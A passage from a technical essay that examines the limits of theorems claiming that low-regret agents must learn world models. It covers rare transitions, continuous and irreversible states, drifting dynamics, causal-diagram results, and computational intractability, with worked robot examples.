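In text or images, almost every exact next state is far rarer than that. Suppose a support agent is waiting for a customer's 20-word reply, and each word could plausibly be any of ten. There are then 10²⁰ possible replies. At a regret limit of 0.5, the depth would have to exceed 4 × 10²⁰ before the bound ruled out a probability of zero for a typical reply. Camera noise and finely measured joint angles also make each exact next state very rare. A model that gives every next state a probability of zero can satisfy the bound for each transition, even though its probabilities add up to 0 instead of 1.

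The guarantee is still strong for deterministic transitions, where the bound is zero. Lu and colleagues measured accuracy on 100 randomly chosen transitions with probabilities between 0.05 and 0.95, so their results provide little evidence about rare events.

A larger world also requires more goals. Nayebi puts the number in the original proof on the order of n·|A|·|S|², where |A| is the number of actions and |S| the number of states. The table gives the number of bets for 50 trials, where k can take 51 values.

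| World | States | Actions | Transitions | Bets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random test environment | 20 | 5 | 2,000 | 102,000 |
| Maze used by Lu and colleagues | 625 | 5 | 2 million | 100 million |
| Device with 40 on-off switches | 1.1 trillion | 5 | 6 × 10²⁴ | 3 × 10²⁶ |

A binary search needs only six of the 51 bets for each transition. For the device with 40 switches, an observer asking a billion questions a second would still need more than a billion years.

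Most real actions can lead to only a few next states, which reduces the number of possible transitions. If a move in the maze can end only in the same cell or one of its four neighbours, about 15,600 transitions remain. Letcher and colleagues call an environment N-local if no action has more than N possible results. They prove that in such an environment, an observer with exact value estimates generally needs N − 1 reward functions if the possible results are known, and 2N − 1 if they are not. With five possible results, that means four or nine reward functions, however many states the environment has.

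### Asking about sets of outcomes

The goal language allows a sub-goal to accept any set of states, so the observer can ask about an event instead of an exact next state. Suppose the reset button starts the machine 30% of the time, at any of 1,000 equally likely speeds. Each speed then has a probability of 0.0003, which bets on 50 trials cannot distinguish from zero. But if a trial counts as a success whenever the machine runs, whatever its speed, the probability of success is 0.3 and the rest of the proof is unchanged. At a regret limit of 0.5, the robot's choices determine that probability to within about 0.09.

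Repeating this for other events gives a coarse model with a probability for each event named in the goals. For the support agent, the events might be that the customer accepts a refund, asks for a manager or stops replying. The customer's exact wording no longer matters, and the number of questions depends on the number of events instead of the number of possible replies.

A coarse model may not work as a simulator. Suppose a machine usually jams again within a minute if it starts at high speed, but runs all day if it starts slowly. A model that gives only the chance of "running" can predict the result of one press but not the machine's state an hour later. To chain predictions, the observer needs events whose states lead to similar futures.

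Grouping the states in which trials begin is harder, because the agent can choose among them. Suppose the robot may press reset on any of several jammed machines, whose buttons work between 25% and 35% of the time. It would use the best machine to get many starts and the worst to get few. In a long series, both branches are almost certain to succeed for any k between 25% and 35% of the presses. The robot can therefore switch anywhere in that range with almost no effect on its chance of success, so the estimate can be off by as much as the machines differ.

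### States that never recur exactly

A robot arm never returns to exactly the same joint angles, so the observer in the proof has no repeated trials to count. *Improved Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Smooth Kernels* (2026) states the usual remedy, which is to assume some form of continuity. The observer could then count a trial whenever the arm is within a distance r of the chosen state.

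Two further assumptions make this work. The arm must be able to get back into that neighbourhood with certainty, and the probability of the event must change by at most L per unit of distance. All the probabilities in the neighbourhood are then within Lr of p, and the Chebyshev step from the original proof gives

|p̂ − p| ≤ Lr + 1 / (2√(m(1 − δ))).

Suppose the chance that a press works changes by at most 0.02 per millimetre, and the observer counts presses within 1 mm of a chosen point. With 1,000 trials and a regret limit of 0.5, the error is at most 0.02 + 0.022. More trials reduce only the 0.022, while reducing the 0.02 requires neighbourhoods smaller than 1 mm, and so more of them to cover the same states. Dividing each joint's angle and speed into ten intervals gives 10,000 neighbourhoods for a two-joint arm and 10¹⁴ for a seven-joint arm.

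The probability of an event can change abruptly even when the dynamics are smooth. If a block always slides exactly 10 cm, the chance that it passes a line can jump from 0 to 1 when its starting point moves slightly. A better measure of error uses test functions, which give each possible next state a score. A model is accurate if its predicted average score is close to the real average for every function in a chosen class. If the class contains every function whose score changes by at most one unit per unit of distance, the largest gap between the two averages equals the Wasserstein distance, which is the least average distance the predicted outcomes would have to move to match the real ones. By this measure, a model that always puts the block 1 mm too far has an error of 1 mm, even though it gives the block's real resting place a probability of zero.

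Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, use test functions to prove a result that covers continuous spaces. They consider goals whose best achievable values equal the averages of test functions, to within an error ε₁. If the agent's memory is enough to predict those values to within ε₂ for every action, the memory also determines the distribution of next states to within 2(ε₁ + ε₂). The result does not require any state to recur, but it does assume accurate value predictions, even for bad actions, and an agent can behave well without such predictions. A small class of test functions also gives only a coarse model. If the only test is the block's average position, a block that always stops in the middle looks the same as one that stops equally often on the left and right. The paper's experiments use a small grid, so they do not test the continuous case.

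Letcher and colleagues also work from value estimates. Their goals are small balls in the state space, and an episode ends with a reward of 1 when the agent enters the ball. An action that leads straight into the ball has a value of 1, while any other action has a value of at most the discount factor γ, because any reward comes at least a step later. For any two different next states, some ball contains one and excludes the other. In a deterministic environment, exact values for balls covering the whole space therefore determine where every action leads.

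This requires infinitely many goals, although four were enough in an experiment with a simulated arm. It is also sensitive to errors. At γ = 0.99, a state inside the ball and a state one step outside it differ in value by only 0.01. With smoother, bell-shaped rewards and sufficiently regular value functions, 2d + 1 goals are enough in d dimensions. For stochastic continuous environments, Letcher and colleagues prove results only for policies that ignore the goal. The case closest to the 2025 theorem, in which outcomes are random and the agent acts differently for different goals, remains open.

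A model whose predicted states are close to the true ones can still produce bad plans. *Dual-Frontier* (2026) bounds the resulting error in a plan's value, but only if the value of a state changes at a limited rate with distance. *Fitted Q-Iteration with Continuous Actions and Adaptive Data* (2026) gives an example where this condition fails. A state between 0 and 1 doubles at each step until it reaches 1, and the reward equals the state. With a discount factor of 0.9, starting at 0 is worth nothing, while starting at 0.001 is worth about 3.9 out of a possible 10. A model that rounded 0.001 down to 0 would miss all of that value. An engineer who extracts a model of such a system needs to know both how large the model's errors are and how strongly the system amplifies them.

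### Events that cannot be undone

An environment isn't communicating if a machine in it can break for good or someone can delete the only copy of a file, because no action leads back to the earlier state. Nayebi argues that the assumption rules out permanently isolated regions, not realistic control problems. But many realistic control problems include things that can break for good.

Suppose each press of the reset button has a probability p of destroying the machine. A robot that must make 20 presses can finish only if the machine survives them all or breaks on the last one. At k = 0, the two branches succeed with probabilities (1 − p)²⁰ and (1 − p)¹⁹p, so the robot's choice shows only whether p is below one half. At every higher k, "more than k" is impossible because the machine can break only once. If p is 0.6, an optimal robot switches at k = 1 and the observer estimates p as 1/20, or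 0.05.

The observer can partly repair this with a goal of the two-alternative kind that Cifuentes studies:

- press once and destroy the machine; or
- press m times without destroying it.

The chance of destruction is p, and the chance of surviving m presses is (1 − p)^m. If p is below one half, the robot prefers survival at m = 1 but switches to destruction as m grows. For p = 0.01, it prefers survival up to m = 458, because 0.99⁴⁵⁸ is just above 0.01, and destruction from 459 onwards. The observer finds p by solving p = (1 − p)^m at the switch. For p = 0.001, the switch comes after 6,904 presses, so finding the probability of a rarer disaster requires much deeper goals.

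Allowing some regret makes the estimate only slightly less accurate. With p = 0.01 and a regret limit of 0.5, the robot first chooses destruction between m = 390 and m = 528, which gives an estimate between 0.0089 and 0.0114. The error is small because halving the chance of survival takes 69 more presses, which is only about 15% of 458.

For the repair to work, both branches should open with harmless actions, such as sounding the horn or flashing a light, because an opening press might destroy the machine before the trials begin. The robot must also be able to return for the next press without further danger. If each return carried another 1% risk of disaster, the switch would come at about m = 230 and the estimate would be 0.0175 instead of 0.01. If p is above one half, the robot prefers destruction from the start, so we learn only that p is above one half.

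A reversible event with a known probability avoids these limits. Suppose the observer knows that a repair step works 90% of the time. The robot can then choose between trying to destroy the machine with one press, which works with probability p, and trying to complete j repair steps in a row, which works with probability 0.9^j. For p = 0.6, it switches to the press at j = 5, which puts p between 0.59 and 0.66. For p = 0.01, it switches at j = 44 instead of m = 459. However, this bet is less robust to regret. With a regret limit of 0.5, the estimate can be wrong by about a factor of two in either direction.

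An agent may have to face such goals without practice. To learn a 1% risk to within about 20% by trial and error, the robot would have to press the button some 2,500 times and destroy 25 machines. It could practice in a simulator instead, but without one it has to work out the risk from manuals, similar machines or general knowledge of physics. The observer can question the robot without destroying any machines, by stopping it after its harmless first action. But to check that the robot's regret is low enough to trust its answers, the observer would still have to destroy machines or have an independent estimate of the risk.

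Richens and colleagues suggest that danger could explain why animals have world models. An animal that had to succeed at their tasks without repeated attempts, perhaps because it might die, would need to meet the regret limit and so would have to learn a model. But their theorem doesn't cover an environment in which the animal can die, because such an environment isn't communicating. Ordinary caution also reveals much less than the bets above. A robot with a safe way to restart the machine will avoid a dangerous button whether the risk is 1% or 50%.

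### What a network shares between states

Nobody trains an agent on every state of a large world. *Deep SPI* (2025), which studies how to update a policy without making it worse, notes that requiring a certain number of visits to each state-action pair doesn't scale, even in finite environments. It proposes learning a representation in which nearby states behave alike. Neural networks do something similar when they use the same parameters for many states, so that experience in one state changes what the agent does in others.

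The 2025 proof covers any policy that meets the regret limit, so sharing does not invalidate it. When the network fails to meet that limit, sharing changes the pattern of its errors.

Suppose 100 machines look alike, and their reset buttons work between 25% and 35% of the time. After ten presses on each machine, an estimate based only on that machine's presses would typically be off by about 14 percentage points. A network that pools all 1,000 presses and uses one estimate for every machine would typically be off by about 3 points. But if another machine looks the same and its button works 90% of the time, a network that uses 30% for it too would be off by 60 points.

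In bets on 1,000 presses, that error adds only 0.6 percentage points to the agent's average regret over all 101 machines. A tester who samples ten machines at random has about a 90% chance of missing the odd one.

Shared errors also tend to be in the same direction, so they compound over a long plan, whereas independent errors of the same size would partly cancel. If each of a plan's 20 steps works 90% of the time and the network estimates 92%, it will put the plan's chance of success at 19% instead of 12%.

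Lu and colleagues found that errors varied across transitions even in agents that stored every probability separately. The average error fell as goals got deeper when they counted only the transitions on which an agent's bets met a regret limit, but it stayed high at every depth when they counted all transitions. Errors were largest for states the agents had rarely visited. A network can also be wrong about a state because that state resembles others that behave differently, so a tester should include such states.

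## Fixed dynamics and an agent that has finished learning

An agent can learn a transition correctly and later be wrong about it because the world has changed. Springs wear, website menus move and software libraries get new versions. If the reset button worked 30% of the time during training and now works 35% of the time, a robot that still acts on 30% will almost always lose certain bets on how many of 1,000 presses will work. The 2025 theorem excludes such cases by assuming that each transition's probability, p, stays fixed.

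A robot that keeps up with the changes might still meet the regret limit. Whether it can decide when to press would then determine what an observer could learn from its choices.

### Trials at fixed times

Suppose the goal sets the time of every trial, which the observer can arrange by padding the goal with sub-goals that any state satisfies. Let pᵢ be the probability of success at trial i, and p̄ the average over all m trials. The trials are still independent, so the two branches still have chances that add up to 1. The number of successes has mean mp̄, and its variance is the sum of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), which is never more than mp̄(1 − p̄). The last step of the original proof uses only the mean and the variance, so the same bound holds for the average:

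|k*/m − p̄| ≤ √( p̄(1 − p̄) / (m(1 − δ)) ).

If the button's chance of working falls steadily from 0.5 to 0.1 over 20 presses, the average is 0.3. An optimal robot switches at k = 6, just as it would if the chance were 0.3 on every press.

An observer who wants today's probability has to choose the number of trials carefully. If p changes by at most ν per trial, the average is within νm/2 of its starting value, and the total error is at most

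1/(2√(m(1 − δ))) + νm/2.

More trials shrink the first term and increase the second. With a regret limit of 0.5 and a drift of 0.0001 per trial, the best number of trials is about 370, which guarantees an error below about 0.055. If the drift is ten times slower, the best number rises to about 1,700 and the error bound falls to 0.026. The bound therefore approaches zero as the drift does, but only in proportion to the drift's cube root.

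This calculation assumes that the drift follows a schedule. If a spring could instead snap at any moment, all presses after that would fail together, and the observer would face the same problem as with a permanent hidden fault.

### Trials whenever the agent likes

In the actual proof, the agent only has to make each trial eventually, so it can wait for a good moment. Suppose the button works 50% of the time by day and 10% of the time at night, when the grease is cold. A robot that has bet on many starts will press by day, and one that has bet on few will press at night. With 200 presses, either bet is nearly certain to succeed for a wide range of k. A robot with a regret limit of 1% can therefore switch bets anywhere from about k = 30 to k = 84, which gives an estimated success rate between 0.15 and 0.42.

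In general, let p_min and p_max be the lowest and highest probabilities, and suppose that both keep recurring. Write X_min and X_max for the number of successes in m trials at each. The best chance of at most k successes is P(X_min ≤ k), and the best chance of more than k is P(X_max > k). If the agent opens with a at k*, the regret limit requires

P(X_min ≤ k*) ≥ (1 − δ) P(X_max > k*) ≥ (1 − δ) P(X_min > k*).

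The second step holds because a higher chance of success on each trial makes large counts likelier. The two ends of this chain form the inequality from the original proof, with p_min in place of p, so k*/m cannot be far below p_min. The same reasoning about the agent's choice at k* − 1 shows that k*/m cannot be far above p_max. Together,

p_min − √( p_min(1 − p_min) / (m(1 − δ)) ) ≤ k*/m ≤ p_max + √( p_max(1 − p_max) / (m(1 − δ)) ).

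Greater depth removes the square roots but leaves the interval between p_min and p_max. To find the ends of this interval, the observer needs a reference event with a known probability, such as a fair coin toss. If the robot's regret is below one half, the observer can find p_max by having it choose between the coin and "more than k", and p_min by having it choose between the coin and "at most k".

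It makes no difference how slowly the probability changes. Suppose the button wears out over many years until it never works. A robot that has bet on "at most k" can wait until then and make 20 presses that are certain to fail, so it wins even at k = 0. Always opening with a is therefore optimal, and the observer's estimate is zero whether the button works 90% or 10% of the time today. Fixing the times of the trials prevents this.

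If the changes repeat, the observer can also make the time of day part of the state and count only presses made at night. The original proof then applies to the night-time probability on its own. This does not work for one-way drift, because the same conditions never recur.

### A world that responds to the agent

Some probabilities change because of what the agent does. Suppose a self-driving car merges successfully 95% of the time if the driver behind yields and 20% otherwise. If 80% of drivers yield, merging works 80% of the time. But if drivers learn that this car always backs off, and only 30% still yield, the figure drops to about 43%, even though the roads and the car's mechanics haven't changed.

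Ghosh (2026), in *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations*, writes this dependence as a sum over the other agents' possible actions. Each term multiplies the probability of an outcome given everyone's actions, which physics determines, by the probability that the others take those actions, which their policies determine. The transition probability one agent experiences is therefore an average whose weights the other agents can change by changing their policies.

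When other drivers react only to what the car has done so far, their expectations can count as a hidden part of the state, with fixed probabilities for each set of expectations. But people may instead react to the policy itself, for example because they have read online how a company's refund agent decides. The result of an action then depends on what the agent would have done in other situations. A controlled Markov process cannot represent this, since P(s'|s,a) has to be the same whichever policy chose a. The observer's estimate therefore has no policy-independent p to approximate. At most, an observer could recover how people respond to each policy.

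Ghosh's experiments suggest that the physical part is still learnable if the data are varied enough. Ghosh trained world models on demonstrations from three coordination tasks, replacing some of the demonstrators' actions with random ones. Without any randomness, a model can confuse physics with habit. For example, a car may learn to accelerate because the next car moves, not because the light has turned green. More randomness reduced the models' errors, by a factor of up to about 100 when they had to evaluate adversarial policies. Across 1,240 trained models, a more accurate causal graph was not associated with better predictions once Ghosh controlled for the amount of randomness. Randomising actions is easy in a simulator, but nobody can do it with human drivers.

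### A theorem built for change

Richens and Everitt vary the world while keeping the agent's payoff fixed, and they tell the agent about each change before it decides. These changes are the source of the observer's information.

The proof relies on causal diagrams. In a causal Bayesian network, an arrow runs from each variable to every variable it directly affects, and each variable has a table giving its probabilities for every combination of values of its direct causes. An intervention replaces one variable's table and leaves the others unchanged. A causal influence diagram adds a decision, which the agent makes after seeing some of the variables, and a utility, a payoff that depends on the decision and some of the variables.

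Suppose the robot must pick up either a spare gear or a spare belt before going to a broken machine. Its payoff is 1 if it brings the right part and 0 otherwise. The gear causes 70% of breakdowns in dry machines and 10% in oiled ones. The belt causes the rest. The observer knows the payoffs but not these percentages.

The changes in the theorem are local interventions. Each alters one variable by a rule that depends only on that variable, such as setting it to a fixed value or swapping two of its values. These rules are well defined whichever way the arrows in the diagram point, so the observer can use them without knowing the diagram. The observer can also mix interventions by applying each with a stated probability. The agent must keep its expected payoff within δ of the best possible for every mixture, including when the observer hides some of the agent's usual inputs.

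To find the 70%, the observer tells the robot that someone has kept the machine dry, and the robot takes a gear. The observer then says that this is true with probability q, and that otherwise someone has cut the belt. A gear is now the right part with probability 0.7q, and a belt with probability 0.3q + (1 − q). These are equal at q = 5/7, so an optimal robot takes the belt when q is below 5/7 and the gear when it is above. From the value of q at which the robot switches, the observer can calculate the gear's share of faults in dry machines as 1/(2q), or 0.7. The observer is using q as a measuring scale, like the lotteries in Nayebi's proof.

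The same method gives 10% for oiled machines. The difference between the answers shows that oiling affects which part fails. If mechanics had instead oiled machines because their belts were slipping, learning that someone had oiled this one on purpose would not change what the robot expected to find, and the two answers would be the same.

The observer can then work back to earlier causes. If the robot's choices show that the gear is at fault in 40% of breakdowns, half of the broken machines must be oiled, because the average of 70% and 10% is 40%. The Alignment Forum post *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* describes the intuition as an induction: to control its payoff under every disturbance, an agent has to know how the payoff's direct causes work, then how the causes of those causes work, and so on.

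Richens and Everitt prove that, for almost all diagrams, the policies of an agent with no regret determine every arrow and every probability among the variables upstream of the payoff. The exceptions are finely balanced diagrams, such as one where a variable changes how widely the payoff varies but never its average.

A robot with some regret may switch a little early or late. At δ = 0.05 the switch can come anywhere between q = 0.68 and q = 0.75, so the estimate lies between 0.67 and 0.74. The error is about 0.7δ, and this theorem has no goal depth that could reduce it. Regret also hides weak causes. If oiling lowered the gear's share of faults only from 70% to 68%, the possible estimates would overlap and the observer would have to omit the arrow. The recovered diagram can therefore miss real arrows, but it never contains false ones. In 1,000 randomly generated environments with two hidden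 variables, Richens and Everitt found that they could recover the causal structure much more accurately than by guessing, even from agents with fairly high regret.

An agent that meets this condition has to know more than the 2025 theorem requires. Transition probabilities usually don't determine which of two variables affects the other if both change in the same step. According to Richens and colleagues, coping with changed environments therefore takes strictly more knowledge than coping with new goals.

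### What the 2024 theorem assumes

The agent's action must not influence the other variables that determine its payoff. Labelling an image satisfies this condition, and so does choosing a spare part, because the choice doesn't change which part has failed. Pressing a reset button violates it, as do most control problems.

The best policy must also depend on how the world behaves. A robot with a spare part that fitted every machine would not need to know about faults. For the same reason, the theorem covers only variables that affect the payoff.

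The agent also has to know which change has occurred. Richens and Everitt argue that this makes their result more general, because an agent that can manage without the information could ignore it. That is correct, but such agents must be rare. If the robot cannot see whether the machine is oiled and nobody tells it, no policy picks the more likely part in both cases. Most uninformed agents therefore cannot meet the regret limit, so the theorem does not apply to them.

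Finally, the list of changes covers every variable that affects the payoff, including those the agent never observes. Engineers who vary a simulator during training usually change a few properties, such as friction or lighting, and do not describe the changes to the agent. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent robust to fewer changes would still know part of the causal model, but they don't prove it.

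The theorem also limits what training can achieve. If maintenance records show only that oiled machines tend to have belt failures, no method can tell from them which causes which without further assumptions. So without such assumptions, no method can use those records alone to train a robot that copes with all the changes in the theorem.

Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, remove the restriction on what actions can influence. They prove that an agent that adapts to distribution shifts must have learned the causal model, even if its actions affect the variables its payoff depends on. They also give conditions under which one robust agent is enough to recover the full model and work out the best policies for other agents in the same environment.

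The algorithm in Ceriscioli and Mohan's workshop paper, *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks* (2025), requires a perfectly optimal agent and an observer who already knows which variables the decision directly affects and with what probabilities. The observer then learns the rest from the agent's choices. In one of the paper's cases, the agent controls a lawn sprinkler. It knows the month, which affects the chance of rain, and its payoff is higher for wet grass and lower for using water. The observer must know in advance how reliably the sprinkler wets the grass, for example, and can then learn how the month affects rain. (The 70% and 10% above come from the paper's worked example.) The 2025 theorem does nearly the opposite, since it recovers the effect of each action, which this algorithm has to be given.

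### When nobody announces the change

An agent that is not told which version of its environment it is in can try to infer this by keeping a probability for every combination of version and state, and updating these probabilities as it acts. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) shows that, over a finite number of steps, planning with such a joint belief keeps the mathematical structure that standard planning methods for hidden states rely on.

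Yamin and colleagues prove that any successful agent must do at least part of this, however it was built. Suppose that two versions of an environment share a state, which I will call the fork, where the good actions in one version are all bad in the other. In each version, every good action at the fork is worth at least g more than every other action. Any policy close enough to optimal reaches the fork with probability of at least ρ, within T steps. If the agent's loss is less than

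½ρgγ^T

for every goal and in both versions, where γ is the discount factor, its memory at the fork must differ between the versions.

As in Nayebi's result on memory, an agent that remembers the same thing in both versions has to act the same way in both, so it acts wrongly at least half the time in at least one of them. The theorem also gives a minimum difference between the memories. With ρ = 1, T = 10, γ = 0.99 and g = 0.5, the limit on the loss is about 0.23. If the agent never loses more than 0.05, its memory distributions must differ by at least 0.78, on a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap. The agent's memory need not distinguish versions that require the same actions.

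Yamin and colleagues tested this in a small gridworld where a corridor leads to a fork with an upper and a lower arm. The agent knows which arm holds its goal, but in one version the "up" and "down" actions are swapped. They trained six kinds of agent for 5,000 episodes, with eight runs of each. They tried to predict the agent's next position at the fork from its internal state and its action, and compared the error with that of always guessing the most common position.

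| Agent | Success rate | Prediction error at the fork | Error when guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Short window of recent states and actions | 0.88 | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| Recurrent network, states only | 0.75 | 0.17 | 0.46 |
| Recurrent network, states and actions | 0.78 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| No memory, told the version | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Recurrent network, told the version | 0.78 | 0.00 | 0.52 |

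An agent without memory could have succeeded half the time by always committing to an arm. It did worse because the two versions gave it contradictory training signals, and it often stayed at the fork until time ran out. The recurrent network scored no higher than 0.78 even when told which version it was in, so the other recurrent agents probably failed more because of training than because of missing information.

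On an agent's first visit to the fork, a simple classifier predicted which version the agent was in from the agent's internal state with an accuracy of 0.48, about the same as chance. On later visits, the accuracy was between 0.97 and 1.00 for the agents with memory and 0.50 for the agent without. The prediction errors are weaker evidence that memory holds a world model, because in this gridworld a single bit determines both the right action and its result.

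The first-visit figure also shows how strict the theorem's condition is. Loss is measured against an agent that knows the version from the start. The corridor looks the same in both versions, so an agent reaching the fork for the first time cannot know which action is right. By the theorem's argument, no uninformed agent in this gridworld can keep its loss below the limit. Yet an agent that finds out by stepping the wrong way and back reduces its payoff of 1 by only about 0.04.

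### Committing before any experience

The 2025 theorem implicitly has the same requirement, because regret is measured from the moment the agent starts and its first action is the choice that reveals p. The agent must therefore know how the world behaves before it has acted there.

Suppose a robot arrives at a new machine and considers every value of p, the probability that pressing the button starts the machine, equally likely. If it has to bet on the number of starts in 20 presses, it will bet on more than nine, because given what it knows, that is slightly more likely than nine or fewer. If p is really 0.3, the chance of more than nine starts is about 5%, and the robot's regret on that bet is 95%. It fails the condition just as badly if it would learn p within an hour as it would if it could never learn it.

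Richens and colleagues accept that agents will have to do some learning on the job in environments too complex to model in advance, and that the speed at which they can interact with the environment will limit this learning. Many current agents already learn on the job. A coding agent in an unfamiliar project reads the files and runs the tests before it changes anything. Its weights usually stay fixed during this work, and its transcript holds what it learns about the project.

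The observer can adapt the bets to such an agent by having it commit later. The goal can begin with enough free steps for 1,000 practice presses and require the opening action only after them. After this practice, the robot has about a 90% chance of switching exactly where an optimal agent would on a bet of 20 presses. Longer bets need correspondingly more practice.

With this change, the robot's choice depends on its record of the practice presses. Suppose two copies of the robot have identical weights, but one has a record of 1,000 presses in which 300 worked and the other has a record in which 700 did. Their bets will reveal probabilities of about 0.3 and 0.7. The weights supply a method for turning records into estimates, while the knowledge about this particular button is in the record. If a copy's record is empty, its bets reveal only the robot's starting assumptions.

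An engineer who wants a model of the agent's current environment would therefore have to question a copy that includes the agent's current transcript. This would hardly be worth the effort for the button, because anyone could count the successes in the transcript. Questioning would be more useful for actions the agent has not yet tried, where its bets show how it generalises from what it has seen.

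Ordinary exploration may also produce too little data, because a robot that gets the machine running on its third press has no reason to press 997 more times.

An agent must also keep learning to keep up with drift, but it then faces the same trade-off as the observer. If p changes by ν = 0.0001 with every press, a robot that relies on its last N presses has a typical sampling error of √(p(1 − p)/N), plus an error of up to νN/2 from out-of-date presses. For p near 0.3, the best window is about 280 presses, which gives a total error of about 0.04. A robot that had stopped learning could be off by 0.1 after 1,000 presses. One that gave equal weight to its last 5,000 presses could be off by 0.25, because most of those presses would be out of date.

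## Unlimited computation, and what it means for a policy to contain a model

In every example so far, the robot has worked out its best bet at no cost. The 2025 theorem permits this because it treats a policy as a mathematical function from histories and goals to actions, and a function has no running time and needs no memory. A real agent has to compute each answer with a program or network of limited size. This matters because an agent can "contain" a model in at least three senses:

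- its policy determines a model, so anyone who knew every choice it would make could calculate the transition probabilities;
- it stores a model in usable form, so reading off a probability takes little extra work;
- it plans with a model, by predicting the results of its actions and choosing between them.

Richens and colleagues write that their theorem establishes the existence of a model in the policy, "not its specific use (e.g. for planning)", and they make no deeper claim about what the agent knows.

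With unlimited computation, the first two senses can differ greatly. The rules of solitaire determine what share of shuffled decks a perfect player could win. An agent could store only the rules and work through all 52! deals, about 8 × 10⁶⁷, whenever someone offered it a bet on that share. Anyone could then work out the share from the agent's bets, to any precision, even though the agent had never stored it. A real agent with the same rules and a minute to think could only estimate the share.

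The gap is much smaller for an agent that answers quickly. With 20-trial bets, five answers are enough to find each probability, so the agent and a short search program together make a slow simulator. In an environment with 20 states, predicting one step takes 100 questions, five for each possible next state. A limit on computation would therefore strengthen the theorem's conclusion, as long as some agent could still meet the regret limit.

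### Planning for every goal is intractable

Even reading the goals is a problem because they are so long. Written out in full, the 20-trial bet has 2²⁰ alternatives with 41 sub-goals each, or about 43 million sub-goals. A 50-trial bet has about 10¹⁵ alternatives. This length comes only from the notation. An agent that accepted "at most 15 of 50" as shorthand could find the better branch by adding up at most 51 binomial terms.

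Other goals are hard no matter how briefly they are written. Suppose the robot walks past 1,000 switches, one per step, and sets each one up or down. A lottery then picks one of 5,000 conditions, such as "switch 3 is up, or switch 170 is down, or switch 402 is up", and the robot succeeds if that condition holds. The goal language can express this with 15,000 alternatives, three for each condition. The robot can have a perfect model of this environment, since the switches always work and the lottery is fair. But to plan well, it has to find a setting of the switches that satisfies as many conditions as possible.

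This problem is called MAX-3SAT. If each condition names three different switches, setting the switches by coin toss satisfies seven eighths of the conditions on average. Johan Håstad proved in 1997 that guaranteeing any larger share of the best achievable result is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are easy to check. Unless P = NP, no planner whose running time grows only polynomially with the problem's size can keep its regret below one eighth on all goals of this kind.

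Computer scientists have proved stronger results for broader classes of problems. Richens and colleagues take their goals from linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens now, next or eventually. Costas Courcoubetis and Mihalis Yannakakis showed in 1995 that planning for goals in the full language can take time that grows doubly exponentially with the length of the goal, though only polynomially with the number of states. (The theorem's goals use only part of the language, so this may overstate their difficulty.)

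Hidden state also makes planning harder. Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that maximising a reward over a fixed number of steps takes polynomial time when the agent sees the state. When it doesn't, the problem is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon showed in 1999 that when the number of steps is unlimited, no algorithm can always decide whether some plan succeeds with more than a given probability.

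The theorem as stated, which assumes a regret limit on every goal, may therefore not apply to any agent that anyone could run, at least for small regret and deep goals. The proof requires much less because it uses only the bets, which are easy to plan for. Even with hidden states, Cifuentes needs only an agent that chooses the right opening and then acts at random.

### A good model with a poor planner

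An agent with limited computation may know its environment well and still make choices that reveal little about it. Suppose the robot knows that the reset button works exactly 30% of the time, and compares the branches of a goal by simulating each one 100 times. In the 20-trial bet on tails, it picks the better branch about 99% of the time even at k = 5, where the two branches are closest. With this many simulations, an observer could easily estimate p from the robot's choices.

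In the bet on unbroken runs, the same robot might have to choose between five starts in a row (probability 0.0024) and 20 failures in a row (probability 0.0008). If it simulates each 100 times, it sees neither run about 72% of the time and has to guess. The observer would mostly record guesses, even though the robot's model is perfect.

Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure can underestimate what an agent knows if the agent plans badly, and that methods that examine its internal activations may detect knowledge that theirs misses. So although low regret is evidence that an agent has a model, high regret is only weak evidence that it lacks one.

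### An agent made of tables

The opposite case is an agent that does well on the bets but contains nothing that resembles a simulator. For an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, such an agent fits in less than six kilobytes. It needs a table with the right opening for each of the 42,000 bets, at one bit each. To carry out the trials, it needs a second table with an action that leads towards each target state from every other state, which takes 380 entries of three bits. It also needs one bit to record whether it has made its opening move, but it doesn't have to count its presses.

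This agent is optimal on every bet that the proof uses, so an observer can recover all 2,000 transition probabilities from it. But the agent itself can't predict or plan. If someone asked it for the quickest way to restart a machine, it would have no entry to look up. Richens and colleagues suggest that learning a set of simple tasks could give an agent enough knowledge of the world to generalise, in principle, to any task, but the table agent has this knowledge without any means of using it.

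Applying the regret limit to every goal would exclude this agent, but a bigger table would satisfy even that limit, since a policy can be any function. For goals with two alternatives at a depth of 41, the table would need about 2⁸²⁰⁰ entries, so it could exist only in mathematics.

The table agent stores a model in fairly usable form. Its entries for the reset button, in order of k, are six b's followed by 15 a's. The number of b's is k*, and dividing it by 20 gives 0.3. The table could be shortened by keeping only the point where each sequence switches from b to a, and dividing those points by 20 would give a list of approximate transition probabilities.

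The person or training process that filled in the tables also needed about as much information about the environment as a model would have required. So one of the paper's practical conclusions survives the lookup-table objection: producing such an agent requires learning how its environment behaves. But the objection does undermine any inference that an agent that performs well on the bets is planning.

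### What Conant and Ashby proved

The good regulator theorem proves much less than its title implies. Conant and Ashby call a regulator optimal if it minimizes the entropy of the outcomes, and their proof assumes that the regulator's response can depend directly on the state of the system.

The main step is to show that an optimal regulator never mixes responses that lead to different outcomes in the same situation. Suppose one did, and the two outcomes occurred 70% and 30% of the time overall, which gives an entropy of 0.88 bits. Shifting some of its responses towards the more common outcome might change the split to 80% and 20%, which lowers the entropy to 0.72 bits, so the original regulator was not optimal. Any responses that an optimal regulator mixes in the same situation must therefore lead to the same outcome, and it can drop all but one of them without changing that outcome. This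 leaves a fixed mapping from states to responses, which Conant and Ashby called a model. They conceded that some optimal regulators are not models in this sense, but described those as unnecessarily complex.

A constant response is also a mapping, so by the 1970 definition a closed valve is a model of the water system. The flow beyond the valve is zero whatever the pressure on the other side. The outcome never varies, so its entropy is zero, and no simpler regulator is possible.

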